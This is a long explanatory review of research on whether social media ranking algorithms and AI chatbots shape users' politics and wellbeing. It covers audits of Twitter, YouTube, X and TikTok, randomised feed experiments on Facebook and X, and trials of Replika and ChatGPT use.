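A newest-first baseline is hard for outsiders to construct because only a company can give it to millions of randomly chosen people. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the old newest-first version. Such a holdout group lets a company measure a feature's effect for years after launch. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. This was an internal audit, since most of the team worked for Twitter, but it remains a standard reference for outside audits.

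The team examined tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. It counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second. The ranked group was four times the size of the holdout group, so the calculation was, in essence:

amplification = (ranked users reached ÷ (4 × holdout users reached)) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 6,000 users in the ranked group and 1,000 in a holdout group one-quarter the size, the holdout count would be scaled up to 4,000. The result would be 6,000 ÷ 4,000 − 1, or +50%.

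In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour in Britain. The difference was statistically significant in every country except Germany. The pattern was much the same when government ministers were excluded, so their presence does not explain it. In countries with sizeable far-left or far-right parties, ranking generally amplified those parties less than moderate ones.

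When the team measured each politician separately, it found no link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose a left-wing party and a right-wing party each have two politicians, and ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 users to 200. In the newest-first timeline, no user sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 users. If ranking shows both left-wing politicians to the same 200 users but shows the right-wing politicians to two separate groups of 200, the left-wing party still reaches 200 users, an amplification of 0%, while the right-wing party reaches 400, an amplification of 100%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that Twitter favours right-wing parties or that it treats politicians of both sides alike.

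The results for news also depended on whose ratings the researchers used to sort articles by their publishers' political slant. Under AllSides' ratings, ranking amplified partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. Under Ad Fontes Media's ratings, the most left-wing sources stood out for their low amplification of 10.5%.

Algorithms still influenced what people in the baseline holdout group saw. They received personalised suggestions of accounts to follow, and they saw posts that others had found through the ranked timeline and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this spillover to make the groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. They did not establish why the right gained more, but they raise the possibility that parties use Twitter differently. If so, a system that only predicts engagement could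 favour one side without being designed to.

### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

YouTube's critics have long argued that its recommendations draw people towards extremism. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues tested this with 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each puppet watched 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. The researchers then recorded each puppet's homepage and had the puppet follow the "up next" recommendations for up to 20 videos. They scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which well-known partisans the people who shared them followed on Twitter.

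The homepages mostly matched the puppets' politics. The top recommendation was a very left video for 58.0% of the very left puppets and a very right one for 65.5% of the very right. Very left puppets still got a video from the right in that place about 16% of the time. The like-minded videos became only slightly more extreme further along the trail, with their average position moving from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left puppets and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very right ones.

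The audit gave more cause for concern about conspiracy, "alt-right" and other channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. Their share of recommendations grew along the trail, most for very right puppets. It never exceeded 2.5%, yet more than 32% of puppets encountered at least one such video. A low rate per recommendation can still expose many people to the material, because a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives a 33% chance of at least one encounter.

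Haroon and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion from the audit a year earlier, writing in a 2022 preprint that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". They based this on shifts from −0.80 to −0.86 and from +0.78 to +0.83. In the published version, the shifts were smaller and the team no longer considered them meaningful.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) object that audits lack the right comparison and can assume far more extreme viewing than any real person does. Few people, for example, watch 100 political videos in a row, all from one side. The researchers built their own test using real viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen had recorded. They chose 125 histories, 93 of them with heavy far-right viewing, a pattern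 found in only about 1% of the histories sampled.

For each person's viewing history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed recommendations, one choosing the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos, although a few remained on the homepage.

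These results are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues because the baselines differ. A far-right viewer can get many more far-right recommendations than a centrist does and still get fewer than they would choose. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports similar evidence from an audit of Twitter, in which sock puppets that ignored the platform's suggestions of whom to follow ended up in more uniform networks than sock puppets that used them.

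For slow harms, though, a person's own choices are an unreliable baseline, since past recommendations may have shaped them. If YouTube had gradually given some people in the Nielsen panel a taste for far-right videos, that taste would appear in the experiment as their own preference. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and took place after YouTube changed its system in 2019. It is good evidence that recommendations were not pushing committed viewers further in 2023, but it can't show how those viewers became committed.

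### Election feeds and AI agents

Morosini and colleagues tried to make sock puppets more lifelike by using an AI model to control them. They used census and survey data to invent 14 people with different backgrounds and politics, and gave each 80 accounts on X. For every post, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether a person of that description would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. They divided their time between X's ranked For You feed and its newest-first Following feed, and recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.

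| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Change in For You feed | Change for left-leaning accounts | Change for right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising (sets groups against each other) | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

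*The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Toxic posts had the largest relative increase, but they started from a low level, so the ranked feed added only about 1.5 of them per 100 posts on average, compared with more than five political posts per 100. Left-leaning accounts saw far more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no clear change. The ranked feed increased right-leaning posts about equally for both groups, which suggests that X was doing something other than matching posts to each user's politics.

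These figures again depend on the baseline. The For You feed includes posts by strangers and the Following feed doesn't, so the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds and can't isolate the effect of the ranking. The agents had also chosen whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. If those suggestions already leaned right, the Following feed would too, and the audit would miss that part of X's influence.

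Within each set of 80 accounts, the team also changed the apparent age, gender or location of some while keeping the AI agent's instructions the same, a test that is nearly impossible with people. On average, this made little difference to what X showed the accounts. Of 252 results for particular personas, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and the effects went in different directions. Being young may therefore change what X shows a conservative in one way and a progressive in another, so that the effects cancel out in the average. The team regards this part of the work as exploratory because each group had 20 accounts.

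It is unclear how closely such agents resemble people. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, found that agents' behaviour gives ranking systems weaker signals of individual taste than people's does. If this is also true of the agents on X, the audit may understate how much X tailors feeds to real users. The accounts were also new, and the agents were prompted to react to at least one post in five. Their reactions helped to shape what X showed them next, so these problems make the exact size of the effects less certain. They matter less for the comparison between feeds, since the same agents used both. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* also describes an earlier audit, with 120 sock puppets of a more conventional kind, which likewise found that right-leaning accounts gained most when X showed posts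 to people who didn't follow the author.

When no newest-first feed is available as a baseline, auditors can compare accounts with one another. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit that ran sock puppet accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia from April to November 2024. Partisan puppets spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. In 323 usable runs, Republican puppets received about 11.8% more recommendations in line with their own party than Democratic puppets did, and Democratic puppets received about 7.5% more recommendations in line with the opposing party than Republican puppets did. Most of the imbalance came from videos that attacked the other party.

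This establishes an asymmetry but not its cause. The imbalance remained after the team allowed for likes, views, shares and comments, so popularity doesn't seem to explain it. But TikTok doesn't publish watch times for each video, and viewers may have watched Republican attacks for longer. The team could also judge only videos with transcripts, about 23% of the unique videos recommended, although a check suggested that the rest had a similar partisan mix. Popularity does seem to matter for some political content. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025) used about 200 sock puppets and found early signs that popular campaign posts reached all kinds of accounts, including those that followed nobody.

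Smaller audits also attract headlines, and their labels should be checked just as carefully. Before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany, the campaign group Global Witness ran eight TikTok accounts, and TikTok showed seven of them more right-wing posts. *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a fact-check of the original figures, points to a calculation error and raises the question of what the group had counted as "right-wing".

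### Comparing chatbots with web search

Auditors can also compare a chatbot's answers with a baseline, even though a chatbot doesn't rank posts. In September 2026, the University of Copenhagen announced in *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* that chatbots offer a narrower range of information than Google. For the underlying study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright, Masud and colleagues asked 27 language models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and phrased the request in 200 ways for each topic. They used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and software to group the claims that meant the same thing.

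The team then borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species, called Hill-Shannon diversity. If *p* is the share of all claims that belong to a given group, the formula is:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The score is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as those in the sample. Four claims that each make up a quarter of the total score 4. If one claim makes up 70% and the other three 10% each, the score falls to about 2.6, because a reader would keep seeing the same claim. Larger samples tend to contain more rare claims, so the team also trimmed the samples to make the comparison fair.

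As a baseline, Wright and colleagues used up to 40 web pages from a Google search on each topic. The search results had an average diversity score of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The university's announcement described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but as a percentage of Google's score the gap is 15.7%. The true gap is probably larger, because the team could not trim the search results in the same way and thinks the search score is too low.

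The study also found encouraging results that the warning about a "narrow slice" omits. Diversity rose over the three years covered in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Models also gave more varied answers when they could draw on web pages. However, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and answers on country-specific topics often reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia.

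The study compares the range of claims available from web search and from chatbots, but hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about a topic or asks a chatbot the same thing in 200 ways. Someone who reads only the first search result may meet fewer claims than someone who asks a chatbot once. The measure also counts false claims, so some of the web's extra variety may be error. However, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked only at valid answers and still found that leading models often reduce a large set of them to a few standard ones, so error is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

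### From exposure to harm

An audit can establish that a system shows people more hostile posts or fewer ideas. Sock puppets can't show whether this harms people, because they have no opinions or friendships for the system to affect. Even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. Morosini and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and others which found that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase polarisation, so a feed with more of those views won't necessarily reduce it. In the French study of TikTok, about a fifth of the comments under videos of violence condemned it, so view counts for those videos are a poor measure of support for violence.

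People may also find the same material elsewhere. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research finding that the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, had little effect on how much conspiratorial content people consumed overall. An audit of Parler alone would have recorded a complete end to exposure there. An audit can also understate harm, because a ratio of 1 means only that ranking adds nothing to the baseline, and the baseline may be harmful if the people someone follows post insults all day.

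Audits can still help researchers decide what to test. For example, the finding about toxic posts on X suggests that a trial of the ranked feed should look separately at left-leaning users, whose exposure changed most. Such a trial has to change what real people see and then measure what they think, feel or do. An analysis of the posts in their feeds, like the one in a later experiment on X, can help explain the result.

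## Do changes to a social media feed change people's politics?

Several teams have changed what thousands of people see on social media and then surveyed them about politics. The earliest large trials, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes. Later trials that included X found small effects, one on people's opinions about policy and others on their feelings about the parties. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams altered different parts of the feed and measured different outcomes.

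### The 2020 election trials

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta and registered their analysis plans before they had the data. They had the final say over the papers, and Meta could not block the results. But the experiments ran on Meta's own systems, and that later led to a dispute.

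Some critics of ranking systems had proposed a return to feeds that show the newest posts first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of volunteers on each platform such a feed for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Their affective polarisation, polarisation on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

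Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* describes a second trial, in which researchers removed all reshared posts (those that one user passes on from another) from people's Facebook feeds. This did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

The third trial, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested the idea that people become hostile because they mostly hear from their own side. The researchers found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random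 half of 23,377 users. They demoted all posts from these sources, including family news and recipes, because nonpolitical posts can still remind people which side they belong to.

The change to the feed was large. People in the control group typically saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while those in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them like-minded. Most of the replacements came from politically neutral sources, and the share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People in the treatment group also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly counteracted the change.

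Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of their eight main measures of political attitudes. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on every measure. They also made 272 comparisons to look for effects in particular groups, such as strong partisans or people with little political knowledge, and found none.

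This is strong evidence against a large effect. But the limit of 0.12 SD doesn't rule out a shift of 0.1 SD, which can still matter across a whole population. The trial was more sensitive to changes in affective polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues calculate that it could detect a change as small as 0.019 SD among the participants.

The researchers offer several reasons why such a large change to the feed had so little effect. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and people also get information from television and friends. Opinions may be especially hard to change during a heated election campaign. The trial also couldn't undo any effects of earlier years of Facebook use. For ethical reasons, the team reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, and they warn that an increase might have raised polarisation more than the reduction lowered it.

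### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

After the election, while the trials were still running, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranking system to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Such emergency changes are called "break glass" measures (Tech Policy Press, *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*). In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not accounted for these changes. The control group in the newest-first trial used the ranked feed, and Bagchi and colleagues showed that the measures had reduced the amount of misinformation this group saw.

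For example, suppose Facebook's usual ranking would show someone ten false claims a week, its emergency ranking would show five, and a newest-first feed would show eight. In a trial during the emergency, switching to the newest-first feed would add three false claims a week, but in the same trial at a normal time, it would remove two. Readers of the first trial might wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

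*Science*, which had published the trial, printed the criticism in September 2024. It also ran an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), to make the caveat more prominent. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed as an independent observer, told the journal that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

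The criticism doesn't overturn the finding on attitudes. The trial still assigned feeds at random, so it remains a fair comparison between a newest-first feed and the feed Facebook was running at the time. But that feed was milder than usual for part of those three months, so the trial provides weaker evidence about Facebook's ordinary ranking system, which is what most readers wanted to know about. The trial also shows a risk of working with a platform, since the company can change the control condition partway through. Independent researchers face the same risk and may not learn of the change.

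### Changing a feed with a browser extension

Browser extensions can rearrange a feed as well as record it. This lets researchers test a ranking system that the company has never offered, without the company's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025.

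When a participant opened X's ranked feed, the extension intercepted the posts before they appeared on the screen and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then sent the posts back in a new order. This took about three seconds, so the team added the same delay for the control groups.

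The study had two trials with 1,256 people in total, all Democrats or Republicans. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, and exposure rose by 23%. The extension could only rearrange what X sent to each person, so the team took the extra posts from other participants' feeds. Each trial lasted ten days, and the extension changed nothing for the first three.

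The day after the trials ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison applies only to the size of the changes, since nobody knows whether the effect would last.

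Hostile posts also affected people's moods. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer of them rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more rated it about five points higher. These effects had disappeared by the final survey. The changes in warmth remained, but the trial ended too soon to show how long they would last.

The two trials support each other because their effects went in opposite directions, as expected. Each result is less certain on its own, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17 degrees, so the true effects could be close to zero. The participants were also unusually exposed to politics, because the team excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political posts. Most participants noticed no change to their feed, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers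 they thought the researchers wanted.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking of their own design, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the one X used in the summer of 2023. They didn't need X's cooperation, because users could choose between the ranked feed and a newest-first feed in the app. The team recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid them a small amount to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

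Before the trial, about three-quarters of the participants (3,759) had used the ranked feed, and the rest (1,206) had used the newest-first feed. The team could therefore measure the effect of turning the algorithm off for the ranked-feed users and turning it on for the newest-first users. The table shows the average answers at the end of the trial.

| Feed before and during the trial | Top priorities that match Republicans' | Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | Does not view President Zelensky positively |
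|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first throughout | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Newest-first, then ranked | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Ranked throughout | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Ranked, then newest-first | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed (second row) gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who had left the ranked feed (last row) hardly changed, and turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political measures. The switch-off experiment had three times as many people as the switch-on experiment, so it would very probably have detected a reversal of the same size.

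Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The change in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to be sure.

To find out why the effects differed, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what X showed people. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the newest-first feed, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%. The feeds differed much more in who had written the posts. News organisations accounted for 26.7% of the newest-first feed but only 11.3% of the ranked one, which contained more posts by political activists and entertainers.

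Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end of the study, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The accounts they newly followed were especially likely to belong to conservative activists. A newest-first feed shows posts from all the accounts a person follows, so these follows still affect what the person sees after the algorithm is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that if the people who had moved to the ranked feed switched back, their feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed.

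Turning off the algorithm therefore doesn't give people the feed they would have had if they had never used it (a small case of hysteresis). Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may already follow the activists it recommended, and will keep seeing their posts. This could also explain why the newest-first trial on Facebook and Instagram found no change in people's politics, since its participants had used ranked feeds before it began.

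The explanation is plausible but not proven. The trial never turned the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so it doesn't show directly that the effect persists. People who started on the newest-first feed had chosen it themselves. They were older and better educated than the others and used X more for news. The difference between turning the algorithm on and off remained when the team adjusted for such traits, but people who want control over their feed may react differently to a change in it. The evidence on followed accounts comes from only 556 of these people. The share who followed any conservative account rose by less than four percentage points, so it is uncertain whether new follows explain the whole change in opinions.

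### Five new rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternatives to the ranking systems of Facebook, X and Reddit. Three came from a competition for researchers, and two were based on software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped to fund the study. A browser extension applied these rankings to people's feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 people in the sample got one of the five rankings or the platforms' usual feeds.

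The table shows the effects on two of the outcomes. The team measured affective polarisation by combining the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. A negative number in the last column means people had worse experiences on the platforms.

| Ranking | What it did | Affective polarisation (SD) | Experience of the platforms (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
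| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' voters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
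| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

The combined fall in polarisation of 0.027 SD is small. On average, people felt about 40 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the rankings reduced this gap by about 1.5 degrees. That change was not quite statistically significant on its own (95% confidence interval from about −3.0 to +0.1). People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own.

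Stray and colleagues had planned to examine ten main outcomes, and they report no correction for testing that many. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if nothing has changed. By a rough calculation from their figures, the result for polarisation has a p-value of about 0.02, and the simplest correction for ten tests would require a value below 0.005. The decline in people's experiences would pass that stricter test.

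The result is also more credible because the team registered in advance the outcome and the plan to combine the five rankings, and designed four of the five to reduce polarisation. All five estimates point in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because the team compared every ranking with the same control group. If that group became a little more polarised by chance, all five rankings would appear to reduce polarisation.

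The remaining survey outcomes show little sign of a broad improvement. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other party, wellbeing or knowledge of the news, even though one ranking added news to the feed. They did increase trust in other people, a secondary outcome. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20, while time on X rose by 0.32, so a less divisive feed need not greatly reduce the time people spend on a platform.

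Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 kept it for a week and entered the sample, and just 3,739 answered the last survey. The early losses can't have biased the comparison, because the extension didn't change anyone's feed for at least the first two weeks. Later losses could have biased it if one of the rankings had driven away people who disliked it, but people left the study at similar rates in every group. The bigger problem is that the results may not apply to other users. The team contacted more than 250,000 people to find its sample, 62% of the sample leaned Democratic, and people who keep a researcher's extension for months may differ from other users in ways that nobody measured.

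The extension also worked only in a desktop browser. It recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes of use a day across the three platforms, while the same people still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform changed the feed for everyone on every device, partly because people who write posts would adapt to the new ranking. That is reasonable, but the trial doesn't test it. The last survey took place three to four months after the rankings began, so the result covers less than the study's full six months, though far more than the single week in the trials by Piccardi and colleagues.

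### Why the results differ

| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Time before last survey | Effect on feelings towards parties | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking turned off | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Up to 3 months | None found | None found |
| A third less from like-minded sources | Facebook, 2020 | Up to 3 months | None found | None found |
| Ranking turned off | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | None found | None found |
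| Ranking turned on | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | None found | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Hostile posts moved down | X, 2024 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer | Not a main outcome |
| Hostile posts added | X, 2024 | 7 days | Other party 2.5 degrees colder | Not a main outcome |
| Five new rankings | Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | 3–4 months | Polarisation down 0.027 SD | Not a main outcome |

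The trials differ most clearly in how much hostile material they removed. Hostile political posts made up about a tenth of the feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied, and the extension removed nearly all of them. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or about one post a day. Facebook's newest-first feed also reduced uncivil content, but it added political posts and untrustworthy sources, which may have cancelled out any benefit. The last two trials are good evidence that these popular remedies do little for polarisation, but they don't show that the content of a feed is harmless.

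Politics also makes up a much larger share of the feed on X than on Facebook. Nearly half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded were political, so the same change in ranking can affect many more political posts on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers only mixed evidence that the platform matters. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankings began, the fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. But when they left out only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the fall was 0.027 SD again.

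Turning off a harmful feature can have an effect. Piccardi and colleagues found effects of similar size when they removed hostile posts and when they added them, although all three trials that turned off ranking or reduced like-minded sources found none. Followed accounts could explain this difference. A newest-first feed still shows the angry posts of an activist whom the user already follows, whereas the extension moved such posts down no matter who wrote them. If this explanation is right, a remedy has to cover posts from accounts that people chose to follow under the old system.

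Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which attitudes it measures. A study of X's algorithm that measured only affective polarisation, or how people feel about the parties, would have missed the algorithm's political effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these feelings are too settled to change quickly, while opinions on recent events are easier to move. But Piccardi and colleagues changed those feelings within a week. Perhaps each kind of content mainly affects the attitude it addresses, so that conservative commentary changes opinions on policy and insults change feelings about opponents. No trial has tested this directly.

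The two browser-extension studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. The 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap in warmth between the two parties, which narrowed partly because people felt cooler towards their own. The estimates are also uncertain enough to be compatible. The smaller estimate could be due to milder changes to the feed, less time on the altered sites or an effect that fades, but it isn't possible to tell which from these studies.

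The trial by Gauthier and colleagues provides the most important warning about measuring slow harms. Most people on a large platform have used its ranking system for years, so a trial that turns it off may find no effect even if the system has changed their politics. Nyhan and colleagues recommend longer experiments and trials with new users. A company could also compare the attitudes of people in a holdout group with those of other users, which the published study of Twitter's holdout group did not do.

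## Do AI assistants change their users over weeks of use?

Most people in the feed trials had used a ranking system for years before the research began. AI assistants are newer, so researchers can still start people on one and track whether they change. They can also change how an assistant behaves or pay its current users to stop, and each of these three designs measures a different effect.

| What the researchers do | Question the trial can answer | What it leaves open |
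|---|---|---|
| Give people a chatbot | What do the first weeks of use do? | Effects of years of use, or on people who seek out a chatbot themselves |
| Vary how a chatbot behaves | Does one trait, such as flattery, make a difference? | Whether people would be better off with no chatbot |
| Pay current users to stop | What does an existing habit do to the people who have it? | Changes that remain after people stop |

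Suppose an office worker has used ChatGPT for two years and no longer asks colleagues for help. A three-week trial with new users would be too short to reveal this change. A trial comparing two versions of ChatGPT would also miss it if both replaced colleagues equally well. Taking ChatGPT away could reveal it if the worker went back to asking colleagues before the trial ended.

### Starting to use a companion chatbot

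In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. Both tasks meant typing alone at a screen, so the comparison isolates the effect of the companion. Over three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives, or in how much they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

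The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the other group after one week and after two (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference had disappeared by the last day. Replika was less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group said they had kept playing.

These results are reassuring only about large effects. With 78 and 77 people remaining in the two groups, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, several times larger than most effects in the feed trials. The participants also hadn't chosen to have an AI companion. Someone who downloads Replika because they have nobody to talk to may respond differently.

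In the Replika group, people who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more, which Guingrich and Graziano see as a possible cause for concern. But most of those reported effects were positive, and the same people showed no significant difference on the separate measure of social health. The researchers also didn't assign people to see Replika as humanlike, so the pattern may reflect other differences between people who see it that way and people who don't.

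### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The same problem affects the best-known result from a larger trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on how people fared. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Guingrich and Graziano point out in their review of the trial that these associations were small.

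The loneliness may have come first, as in the earlier example of the isolated user. Researchers call this problem self-selection because people chose how long to talk. In the invented figures below, the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

| | Long daily sessions | Short daily sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 60 | 40 |
| Other people | 30 | 70 |
| Share who are lonely | 67% | 36% |

Heavy users are nearly twice as likely to be lonely as light users, but only because lonely people were more likely to choose long sessions. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start, but they can't remove it. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and the starting survey won't account for that.

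Heavy use could still do harm, but to find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much people use a chatbot, for example by limiting some to five minutes a day and asking others to use it for thirty. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use will necessarily harm people, and notes that the trial had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but without such a group, researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

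In its summary, OpenAI reports that voice conversations were associated with better wellbeing when they were brief and worse wellbeing when people used them for long periods each day. Self-selection complicates this finding too, because the trial assigned the voice but not the length of the conversations. OpenAI also reports that a small group of users accounts for most emotional use, so a reassuring average across all users might not show harm to that group.

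### Making the assistant warmer or more flattering

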